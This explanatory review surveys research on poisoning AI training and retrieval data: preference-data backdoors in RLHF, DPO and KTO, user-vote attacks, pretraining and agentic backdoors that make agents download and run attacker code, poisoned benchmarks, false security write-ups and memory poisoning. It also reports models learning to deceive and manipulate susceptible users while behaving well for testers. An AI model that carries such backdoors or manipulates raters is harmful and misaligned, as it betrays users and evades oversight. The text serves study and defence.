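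When Wang and colleagues reversed labels at random among pairs where raters had preferred the shorter answer, instead of selecting them carefully with RankPoison, only 57% of answers were longer. Random reversal also did more visible damage, raising the share of harmful answers from 7% to 14%, compared with 10% for RankPoison. But choosing the labels carefully required access to the entire dataset, which they describe as a worst case.

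They also tried a simple defence, discarding the 5% of examples that the reward model fitted worst. The share of longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 10% to 12%. Some honest ratings are also hard to fit, and this kind of filter can't separate them from false ones.

### Corrupting the reward model is easier than corrupting the chatbot

A single hired rater sees far less of the data. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a rater who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to each, and marks the more harmful answer as the safer one. The rater wants the trigger to make the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request. The researchers altered a published Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 safety comparisons and used it to train Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

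With 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) poisoned, the smaller reward model picked the safer answer only 43% of the time when the trigger was present. The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Comparisons poisoned | Reward model picks the safer answer, no trigger | Reward model picks the safer answer, trigger present | Backdoor in the finished chatbot |
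| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | 75% | 42% | No |
| 3% | 74% | 38% | Only with a second pass of PPO training, or for one harmful topic |
| 4% | 74% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 74% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 74% | 27% | Yes, and stronger |

The attacker therefore needed about ten times as many false comparisons to plant the backdoor in the chatbot as to mislead the reward model. During PPO the chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker controls only some of the prompts. The backdoor forms only if the chatbot produces harmful answers to triggered prompts and receives high scores for them. More poisoned prompts give it more chances to do so. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that this kind of training tolerates false labels because honest raters disagree so often.

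Baumgärtner and colleagues found a similar bottleneck, estimating that an attacker who poisoned only the reward model would probably fail unless the chatbot already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. They suggest taking the data for the reward model and for fine-tuning from different sources. When they used a clean reward model to rank a poisoned chatbot's early answers, it rarely picked the planted ones. This result is promising, but it does not fully test the defence because they did not retrain the chatbot on those picks.

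Rando and Tramèr's attack relied on assumptions that favored the attacker. Nobody checked the labels, the developer reused the rater's prompts during PPO, and the same person wrote each prompt and judged the answers. Rando and Tramèr point out that having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would make training more robust. They regard a 5% poisoning rate as probably impractical. Screening out harmful requests wouldn't help, though, because safety datasets deliberately include many of them.

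### Attacks on DPO

DPO trains without a separate reward model, which might make it easier to poison. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues used the same Anthropic dataset to plant the same kind of backdoor in three 7-billion-parameter models. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data can be enough, compared with at least 4% for PPO.

That comparison depends on which examples the attacker poisons. When Pathmanathan and colleagues picked examples at random, they still needed to poison 4–5% of the data. To get down to 0.5%, they first trained a clean copy of the model, then reversed the comparisons on which that copy separated the two answers most strongly. To do the same, an attacker would need the clean dataset and a model very similar to the developer's. Llama 2 shared almost none of its most influential examples with the other two models,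 so examples chosen with one model might not work as well on another.

More training also made the attack stronger. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. After two passes through the data, poisoning the chosen 0.5% led to a rating of 2.09, barely above the 1.99 from poisoning a random 0.5%. After five passes, the rating reached 3.42, about the same as for a random 4%. A smaller λ, which lets the chatbot move further from its starting copy, also strengthened the attack.

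Rando and Tramèr tried poisoning the most harmful conversations, but this worked no better than poisoning conversations chosen at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages weaken the effect of carefully selected poison, while DPO does not.

Without a trigger, poisoning was much harder. Poisoning a carefully chosen 25% of the data had only the same effect as poisoning a random 50%, and the team call such rates impractical. A trigger makes poisoning easier because honest raters never rate prompts that contain it, so no honest data contradicts the false labels.

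Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried several filters developed for image classifiers. Discarding the 10% of examples that fitted worst missed most of the poison. Discarding the best-fitting examples caught about 60% of the carefully chosen poison but did poorly against random poison, and a developer wouldn't know which kind to expect.

Poisoning rates from these experiments can't be compared directly, because one team counted brand mentions, another measured length and others scored harmfulness. *PoisonBench* (2024) was an attempt at a common test for preference data, with one task for inserting content and another for weakening a model's alignment.

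### Ordinary users who can only vote

In a study published in July 2025 by Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM, the attacker is an ordinary user who types prompts and clicks thumbs up or down. The user can't write the chatbot's answers or add examples to a dataset, but can write a prompt that leads the chatbot to produce a false statement some of the time, then vote for that statement whenever it appears.

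The team used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 came from the attacker and 1,800 stood in for ordinary users. The false claims concerned things that don't exist, including an animal called a "wag" that supposedly lives in the African jungle. The team tested whether the model had absorbed a claim by giving it questions with one false and one reasonable answer and counting how often it assigned the false one a higher probability.

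| What the attacker could do | Share of questions on which the false answer won |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the original model) | 5% |
| Vote on answers to misleading prompts | 51% |
| The same, with the question the attacker wanted to influence added to each prompt | 65% |
| Write training examples directly | 97% |

So votes alone had more than half the effect of full access to the data. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack. The model also learned claims it could not have seen before, which counts against some people's earlier view that preference tuning changes only a model's tone and manners.

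The questions had only two answers, however, so guessing would score 50%. A result of 51% shows that the votes removed a strong preference for the reasonable answer, but not that the chatbot would mention wags in conversation. The 65% result is better evidence that the chatbot had come to favour the false claim.

The attack could also make a model prefer insecure code. Hilel and colleagues voted for code that skipped a security check when connecting to a financial website. The model went on to favour the unsafe version in 53% of tests, up from at most 3%. This took much more poisoned data, 40% of 5,000 examples.

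A 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, presented at an ICLR workshop, reports that the effects persist under DPO as well as KTO.

### Do honest votes dilute dishonest ones?

Hilel and colleagues tested how much one dishonest user matters among many honest ones. They used four invented financial headlines, including one about a sudden 9% fall in the American stock market. They varied the numbers of false and ordinary votes, and trained the model 240 times for each combination.

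With 2,000 ordinary votes and no false ones, the model favoured the false headlines 27% of the time. Adding 1,000 false votes raised that to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary votes, the false votes raised the figure from 32% to 73%.

Diluting the attacker's votes with ordinary ones helped, but not much. With five times as many ordinary votes, the attacker's share of the votes fell from 33% to 9%, while the effect of the attack fell from 58 percentage points to 41. A proportional drop would have reduced the effect to about 16 points.

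A 9% share is still a lot for one person to supply. On a service that trains on a million votes at a time, it would take 90,000 votes, and 1,000 false votes would make up only 0.1%. The effect of those 1,000 votes would depend on whether the number of false votes matters more than their share, and other experiments disagree about this. Souly and colleagues found that a roughly fixed number of documents was enough to poison pretraining, however large the dataset. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share mattered more in their experiments, because two passes over data with 3% poison gave a weaker backdoor than one pass over data with 5%. The result for KTO lies somewhere between the two.

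The ordinary votes in this experiment also did little to counter the false headlines. They concerned unrelated subjects, so none of them contradicted the headlines. Zephyr could learn little new from them, because its developers had already trained it on the dataset they came from. On a real service, thousands of people might ask about the stock market, see the false headline and vote it down, so a fairer test would include such votes.

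An attacker would probably avoid that opposition by picking a subject that few people ask about. Few people would then see the false answer, but it could still matter a great deal to those who did, such as patients with a rare allergy. Targeting breaking news might reach more people, because the attacker could vote before others started asking about it.

A more credible reassurance is that a service can limit how many votes it accepts from each account, which would force an attacker to use many fake accounts (a Sybil attack). It can also give less weight to raters with a poor record.

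Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small. It covered one model, two invented things, four headlines and one security flaw, and all the votes were simulated. They did not attack a live service, and they note that companies may already filter out such votes. The study shows that voting can be enough to plant a false claim, but it does not establish how many votes an attacker would need against any chatbot now in use.

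### Poison at more than one stage

Developers tune a chatbot in several stages, often with data from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when more than one stage is poisoned. Like Rando and Tramèr, they tried to plant a trigger that unlocks harmful answers, using four open models of between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

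The fine-tuning data had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. But when the models were then tuned on clean preference data, the success rate fell to nearly zero, with both DPO and PPO and at every model size tested.

Further tests showed that this had deactivated the backdoor without removing it. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data was clean. When the fine-tuning data was poisoned too, the same 5% brought the harmful behaviour back in the larger models, but not in the smallest one. The poisoned fine-tuning data must have had a lasting effect that the poisoned reward data built on.

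With DPO, the later stage mattered more. These are results for the smallest model:

| Refusal examples poisoned | DPO comparisons poisoned | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare attacks whose poisoning percentages add up to the same total, such as 1.5% in one stage or 0.5% and 1% in two. But the datasets differ greatly in size. The split attack needed about 450 poisoned examples and the attack on DPO alone needed about 640, so splitting had a larger advantage than the percentages show.

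They call the overall pattern the "single-attacker illusion", meaning that each attacker seems harmless when tested alone. The name suits PPO better than DPO, where a lone attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time. That attacker succeeded with 1.5% of examples chosen at random, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues needed 4–5%. Such thresholds clearly depend on the model and the details of training.

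The results for PPO also conflict with earlier work. Rando and Tramèr say that their attack works even when the fine-tuning data is clean, but Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning only the reward model's data at the same 5% rate had almost no effect. Sanderson and colleagues used different models and judged success by reading the answers rather than comparing scores, and nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflict.

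Two attackers with different triggers helped each other much less. In the DPO experiment on Llama 3, the later attacker's trigger made answers far more harmful, while the earlier attacker's trigger had only a slight effect. With PPO, the earlier trigger had no measurable effect. The strongest results therefore require one attacker to reach both datasets, or two attackers to agree on a trigger.

A clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model also gave some protection, because the later poison could no longer revive the backdoor. However, a backdoor planted during the DPO stage survived into PPO. A developer who has found poison in the fine-tuning data can't assume that later tuning removed it, and testing the chatbot with the trigger after each stage may wrongly suggest that the backdoor is gone.

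Sanderson and colleagues left out a training method called GRPO because it usually scores answers with automatic checks, such as whether a sum is correct, rather than with human ratings that a dishonest rater could corrupt. But a program can't check the answers to most of the questions a family asks a chatbot.

### Models that learn to manipulate their raters

A chatbot can mislead the people who rate it. In a mild case, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it was too flattering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues studied more extreme forms by training language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings.

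The models learned to identify and manipulate susceptible users even when these made up only 2% of users, and they behaved properly with everyone else.

A hypothetical example shows why the other 98% offer so little protection. Suppose 70% of users in both groups give an honest answer a thumbs up, while a manipulative answer gets one from 20% of ordinary users and 95% of susceptible ones. A chatbot that manipulates everybody gets a thumbs up 21.5% of the time, and one that is honest with everybody gets 70%. But one that manipulates only the susceptible users gets 70.5%, so training favours it. The gain is tiny, but ordinary users' ratings don't count against it because they never see the manipulation.

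This resembles a backdoor, except that the trigger is signs of a susceptible user. Like a backdoor, it is hard to detect, because a tester who doesn't seem susceptible will see only good behaviour. It also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' example of a child who asks whichever parent will set the easier goal. A chatbot can't usually choose its users, but it can learn which of them are easy to please.

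As in the robot's case, checking who the raters are would not help, because their ratings are sincere. Giving less weight to people who seem easily swayed might reduce the incentive, but it would also ignore the users who most need protection.

Williams and colleagues also tried continuing safety training alongside the feedback and having a second language model filter out problematic answers. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. One likely reason is that a filter removes only the manipulation it can recognise, so users can still reward the rest.

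## Experiments with shared documents, datasets and stored memory

The attackers in the preference experiments all had some tie to the developer, as hired raters, account holders or publishers of a dataset the developer chose to use. A person who publishes a web page needs no such tie, but can't be sure the page will end up in anyone's training data.

### How outsiders could alter web data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two ways to remove that uncertainty. One involved ten popular picture collections that held only the pictures' web addresses, with a caption or name for each. Anyone who wanted to train on them had to download the pictures and got whatever the addresses served that day. Some of the domains had expired and were for sale. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection,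 or about 40,000 pictures.

The team bought six expired domains per collection, served only error messages and logged the visitors. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test what an attacker could achieve, they replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, about one in 400,000, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In another test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene more than 90% of the time.

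Carlini and colleagues also studied how an attacker could poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, and the snapshot program visited articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before the program reached an article would therefore stay in the snapshot even after volunteers had removed it from the live page. They estimated from records of past edits that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot this way. They made no edits themselves, and expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

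The research team warned the keepers of all ten picture collections, and six responded by publishing cryptographic hashes of the pictures. The team also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. Publishing hashes did not become standard practice, however, and three large collections released after the warning had none. Hashes also help only if somebody checks them. Two of the oldest collections had included hashes before the warning, but most download programs ignored them.

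A strict check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resizing. Of 3.3 million pictures in a collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original file exactly. For Wikipedia, the team suggested visiting pages in random order, or adding a delay during which trusted editors could clean up the snapshot. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

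### A fixed share or a fixed number?

Earlier studies of pretraining usually described the attacker's task as controlling some percentage of the text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of it in a 2024 experiment. If success depends on the percentage, large models are hard to poison, because 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 long web pages.

Souly and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Bigger models got more clean text, as they would in practice. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when a trigger appeared, a harmless behaviour the team chose because they could measure it straight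 after pretraining.

The attack succeeded at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, and the share of the training set this made up varied widely between models.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share that was poisoned | One poisoned token in every |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
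| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The largest model trained on nearly 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text didn't visibly weaken the poison's effect. Halving or doubling the clean text for a model of a given size also made little difference.

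Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours. They trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, using poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far and hardly at all on the rate. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened the backdoor.

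A likely reason is that clean text, like honest ratings in preference data, doesn't contain the trigger and so can't contradict what the model learns about it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution. Neither explanation accounts for why Rando and Tramèr found that the share of poisoned data mattered more in preference tuning.

The figure of 250 is also specific to this setting. When the team packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the attack required more of them. The team didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic fine-tuning and preference tuning, and they left open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data.

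### Backdoors in agents that use a computer

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, addresses both of those questions. The team built agents that carry out requests by typing commands on the user's computer. For these agents, the team trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text each, and poisoned 0.1% of that text. The planted behaviour was dangerous this time, because at the trigger the agent would download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. Each model then went through fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, all with clean data.

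The team tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. That trigger needs no planting, because it turns up by itself when the company's own staff use the agent. These are the attack success rates for the largest model:

| After which stage | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
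| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| GRPO | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean training did little to remove the backdoor, and at one point it made the backdoor more effective. The attack rarely succeeded straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor began to work.

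These rates count a request as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A rate of 92.7% could therefore mean a success rate as low as 8% per attempt, and 10.5% could mean one as low as 0.35%. The measure suits a company whose staff run the agent all day, since one success may be enough for the attacker, but it overstates the danger in any single task.

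Larger models were easier to poison. With the company name as the trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. The form of the poison mattered even more. The 92.7% rate came from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as fact, in ordinary prose. Sample dialogues in which an assistant carried out the command produced only 3.2%. The team suggest that clean training can overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than it can correct a belief. Factual-looking prose is also harder for filters to spot than a fake chat transcript.

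Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. On general-ability tests, the largest poisoned model scored 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

In this experiment, 0.1% of the training text was about 500,000 documents. When the team cut that to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, the rare string worked on 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. The documents were short, so 2,500 of them came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues needed to make a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. Teaching a model a dangerous action that lasts through three stages of clean training evidently takes far more poisoned text than teaching it a simple habit that is tested right away.

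The experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training text, because every model trained on the same amount of text and the two rose and fell together. The low-dose results are also uncertain, since each comes from a single run and 50,000 documents gave a lower success rate (0.8%) than 2,500 did. Even at full dose, one run with the rare string ended at 20%, while the average of three runs was 10.5%. The trend with model size is better supported, but the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

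### Higher test scores as bait

An attacker who publishes a fine-tuning dataset has to get developers to choose it. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied the temptation of a higher benchmark score. Benchmarks are the standard tests developers use to compare models, and many developers look for training data that will raise their scores.

Wu and colleagues poisoned between 2% and 10% of the data for three tasks and fine-tuned two models on it, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. In the multiple-choice task, a formatting cue made the model pick the first answer. In the second task, judging the mood of short messages, the model called any message about AI negative. In the third, it refused harmless requests for help preventing self-harm or overdoses.

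In the most realistic case, the attacker controlled only the training data and the benchmark was clean. Scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points, and the backdoors worked at least 92% of the time. In other cases, the attacker had poisoned the benchmark's questions, and the developer trained on those questions or on paraphrases of them. Across all 30 combinations of task, model and case, scores improved and the attack success rate was at least 82%. Paraphrasing by a language model removed triggers made of rare or invisible characters, but not those based on a topic or on the layout of the answers.

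For two of the tasks, most of the gain in scores probably came from the clean examples that made up at least 90% of the data, because Wu and colleagues compared each poisoned model with one that had received no extra training. On an honest benchmark, more poison meant a smaller gain, so a developer who compared the poisoned dataset with a clean one of equal quality would have a slight reason to prefer the clean one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each configuration only once and didn't measure whether developers would adopt the poisoned datasets.

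The attack was much weaker under preference tuning. With 10% of the comparisons poisoned, DPO raised the rate of negative responses about AI from 1% to 30% in a 2.8-billion-parameter model and from 1% to 7% in a 7-billion-parameter model. Yet both models had learned from the poisoned comparisons, since after training they gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of those pairs.

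Both can be true because the DPO formula rewards the chatbot for making one answer more likely relative to another, however unlikely both are. Suppose the chatbot starts out writing the attacker's answer once in a million replies and the rival answer once in a thousand. If training raises the first rate to once in 10,000 and lowers the second to once in 100,000, the attacker's answer becomes ten times as likely as the rival, but the chatbot still hardly ever writes it.

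DPO can still be poisoned, since Sanderson and colleagues' attack on it usually succeeded with a much smaller share of false comparisons. They used a planted trigger, while Wu and colleagues' attack used a broad topic and only one pass through the data, which probably weakened it.

### Documents that an agent looks up

A false claim in a retrieved document does harm only if the agent accepts it as true. Suppose the family's chatbot finds a page that describes a cake as free of nuts but lists almonds among the ingredients. The chatbot can detect that contradiction. Another page claims that almonds are safe for people with nut allergies, which the chatbot can reject if it has learned otherwise. A third page claims that a certain brand of flour now comes from a nut-free factory. The chatbot can't check that claim against anything else on the page or anything it has learned.

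Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, sort false claims in the same three ways. They studied security agents, which look for weaknesses in software and try to exploit them. These agents rely on write-ups that strangers post online, especially when a flaw is new. The attacker in their study can publish a write-up but can't touch the model, the search system or the target. Writing one took the team 30 to 60 minutes.

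Their agent searched a collection of 8,651 write-ups. For each of 11 practice puzzles, the team added a single false write-up and, in some tests, removed the correct ones. The agent rejected claims that were contradicted by source code it could see. When only general knowledge could expose the claim as false, Claude Opus 4 tended to believe it, but the newer Claude Opus 4.6 did not. Both models accepted false claims about how an outside component behaves when it runs, such as how a system library reads network addresses. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were tested on nine puzzles without competing write-ups, and both accepted the false claim in all nine.

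The team then turned to 11 real flaws. Most of the false write-ups claimed that some built-in protection made the flaw harmless. The table shows six of them.

| Software with the flaw | Protection the write-up claimed | Did Claude Opus 4.6 accept the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jenkins | A function that cleans up input | No |
| Log4j | Isolation of outside look-ups | No |
| Redis | A safeguard in memory management | No, though an earlier model did |
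| SharePoint | A guard on stored objects | Yes |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | An extra check on who sends a request | Yes |
| OpenSSL | Protection against memory overwriting | Yes |

Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all three claims about older, well-documented flaws and accepted seven of the eight claims about flaws that became public after its training ended. An agent that accepts such a claim reports a vulnerable server as safe or pursues a flaw that doesn't exist.

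Uncheckable claims did the most harm because the agents had no information that contradicted them. A better model knows more, which is how the newer Claude recognized that the claim about Redis was false, but reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from both the model's knowledge and the material it has been given. Checking the exact software version or running a quick experiment would have exposed some of the false claims, but none of the agents tried either.

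Park and colleagues report that agents accepted uncheckable claims almost without exception. That is partly true by definition, because the researchers looked at which claims the agents had accepted when they sorted the real flaws into categories. The comparison between older and newer flaws avoids this problem, but it uses only 11 cases, and older flaws differ from newer ones in more ways than how easily an agent can check them.

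Two remedies worked under some conditions. In one, the team instructed the agent to separate claims it could verify from those it could not. This cut acceptance from 100% to zero or nearly zero in five puzzles where the agent could check claims against source code. Without such evidence, the instruction can make the agent cautious but can't give it the right answer.

The other remedy was to retrieve several documents and compare them. This substantially reduced acceptance of the false document when correct ones existed, but failed when it was the only one. It would presumably also fail against a Sybil attack, in which one person publishes several write-ups that agree. Park and colleagues raised that possibility but didn't test it.

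### Notes that an agent keeps

If one of these agents had saved its conclusion in persistent memory, the mistake could have remained after the false write-up was removed. A note that a server is protected may not include the fact that the claim came from a stranger's blog. In a later session, the agent might find both the note and the blog and mistake them for two independent sources that agree.

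Attacks on memory differ in how the attacker reaches it. *AgentPoison*, a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues, showed that poisoned entries in an agent's memory or knowledge base can redirect what the agent does. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* groups it with attacks that assume access ordinary web users don't have. Park and colleagues similarly distinguish their own attack, which requires only publishing, from attacks on working agents such as AgentPoison and *MemoryGraft*, many of which require the ability to edit the memory directly or contact with the agent while it works.

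If the experimenter writes the false entry into memory, the success rate measures how strongly the entry steers the agent once it is there, not how easily an outsider could put it there. An outsider would normally need prompt injection to make a private chatbot save the entry itself. A memory shared by a household or an office is more exposed, because anyone who uses it may be able to add to it.

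### From a test corpus to the open web

In the pretraining experiments, the researchers skipped a similar step by putting poisoned documents straight into the training text. On the open web, a crawler has to find a page, a program has to extract its text, and filters then discard most of what is left. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much poison would get through if an attacker posted comments on other people's websites.

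Researchers scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. In the stored copies, they replaced real comments with planted ones about 38 words long, then ran the pages through the same extraction and filtering tools that the developers of an open dataset had used.

| Step | Share that gets through |
| --- | --- |
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
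| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Most attempts would fail only because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 comments, which an automated program could easily post.

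Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 because Souly and colleagues had shown that 250 documents were enough, but the comments are much shorter than those documents. A 38-word comment is about 50 tokens, while each document was about 1,680. To plant the same amount of text, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, which would mean posting some 210,000. The experiments don't show whether the attack depends on the amount of text or the number of documents.

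The content of poisoned text also affects how likely the attack is to succeed. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish that Souly and colleagues had used, but left the meaning of about two thirds of planted false claims intact. Gibberish backdoors, the easiest kind to study in a laboratory, may therefore be among the easiest to remove before the text reaches a real training set.

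Graf and colleagues also trained five small models, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on text that favoured one brand over another. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens made every model favour the attacker's brand about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points of this effect remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. With 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a difference of two or three points is negligible.

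In this experiment larger models lost more of the poison, while in the agent experiment they kept more. The form of the poison doesn't explain the conflict. The agent experiment's poison worked best as statements of fact, and Graf and colleagues used questions with answers, but the poison's success rate in the agents rose with model size for both forms. The lack of a trigger may matter more. Ordinary fine-tuning might weaken a general preference between brands, whereas clean examples never contradict a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain. The models in the two experiments also overlap little in size, and nobody has yet tested both kinds of poison under the same training.

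The estimate of 0.13% could be too high or too low. Some websites hold comments for approval or block automated posting in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal, which would make the true figure lower. Commercial developers use their own crawlers and filters, which could raise or lower it. Graf and colleagues didn't post on live websites because the posts might have harmed readers and polluted other people's training data.

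Their filters also discarded pages that weren't in English, so the estimate doesn't cover other languages. In a language with little text online, the same number of comments would make up a larger share of a model's training data. Carlini and colleagues found that 22 of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions they examined would have been easier to poison than the English one, mainly because an attacker could predict their snapshot times more accurately.

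## Experiments with pointing, demonstration and robot data

A household robot learns from movements as well as text. Its owners point at things, show it how to do chores and record demonstrations that they may share with strangers. Researchers have tested false pointing far less than false text, and the experiments on poisoned demonstrations are recent.

### What a robot has to work out from a gesture

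The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists experiments in which people guided a robot named Leonardo with speech or gestures. In others, people rewarded the robot dog Aibo or the humanoid robot Pepper by touching its sensors. Gestures need interpreting, unlike a touch on a sensor, which can have one fixed meaning.

When the mother points at the toy basket, the robot first has to recognise that she is pointing and not stretching. Then it has to find what she is pointing at. If it misjudges the angle of her arm by five degrees, it will be off by 26 centimetres at three metres, enough to pick the shoe rack beside the basket. It also has to know that she is the mother and not a guest, and to judge her intent, because she might be showing it where the toys go, warning it about a spill or playing a trick. The robot can put the toys in the wrong place because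 of a mistake at any of these steps, so it's impossible to tell from the outcome alone which step failed.

Children face the same difficulty. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which an adult misled preschoolers about which of two bowls hid a sticker. Over ten trials, three-year-olds kept following a false point for longer than a false marker placed on the bowl. The children may have trusted the adult less when she used an unfamiliar signal, or they may have kept trusting her and decided that they had misunderstood the marker.

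A robot that finds nothing where someone pointed can either trust that person less or adjust how it reads pointing. If it adjusts its reading when the person was lying, it may start to misread honest people.

### Helpers and trickers

Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011), in *The Development of Distrust*, studied how children respond to people who mislead them on purpose. Ninety children aged three to five watched videos of an adult advising other adults on which of two boxes held a sticker. The adult was either a "helper", who always pointed to the correct box, or a "tricker", who always pointed to the wrong one. The same adult then advised the child.

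According to New America's *How do Young Children Develop Trust and Distrust?* (2011), three-year-olds trusted 94% of the helpers and 91% of the trickers. Four-year-olds could tell that a tricker was a liar but often took the advice anyway, so recognising a liar and ignoring a liar's advice seem to be separate skills. Only the five-year-olds used what they had seen in the videos when they played the game themselves.

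The older children's caution led them to doubt honest helpers too. Four-year-olds trusted the helpers 68% of the time and five-year-olds only 60%. A child who ignored the advice and guessed would agree with a helper half the time, so the five-year-olds lost most of the benefit of honest advice. The gullible three-year-olds would have found more stickers with a helper than the older children did.

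### The same game with a robot

In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) replaced the child with a Pepper robot. The robot sat at a table with two marked positions, a and b, here called left and right. A person placed the sticker on one of them and told the robot where to look. The robot followed the advice, checked whether the sticker was there and recorded the result. Each person placed the sticker six times, three on each side, and acted throughout as either a helper or a tricker.

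From these records, the robot built a separate Bayesian network for each person. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones influence which. This one has four nodes, each of which can be "left" or "right":

- where the person believes the sticker is,
- where the person indicates that it is,
- where the robot believes it is,
- where the robot looks.

The person's belief influences what they indicate. The robot chooses where to look based on its own belief and what the person indicated.

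Vinanzi and colleagues compared two versions of the robot. They say that the first has a mature theory of mind, the ability to attribute to other people beliefs that differ from one's own. Suppose a tricker puts the sticker on the right and indicates the left. The first version records that he believed "right" and indicated "left". The simpler version assumes that people indicate what they believe, so it records that he believed "left". Its records of the tricker then look the same as those of a helper, and it keeps following the tricker's advice.

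After the six trials, each person indicated the left again, and the robot calculated where to look:

| Version of the robot | Who indicated the left | Probability for looking left | Probability for looking right | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separates belief from indication | Helper | 0.65 | 0.35 | Finds the sticker |
| Separates belief from indication | Tricker | 0.35 | 0.65 | Finds the sticker |
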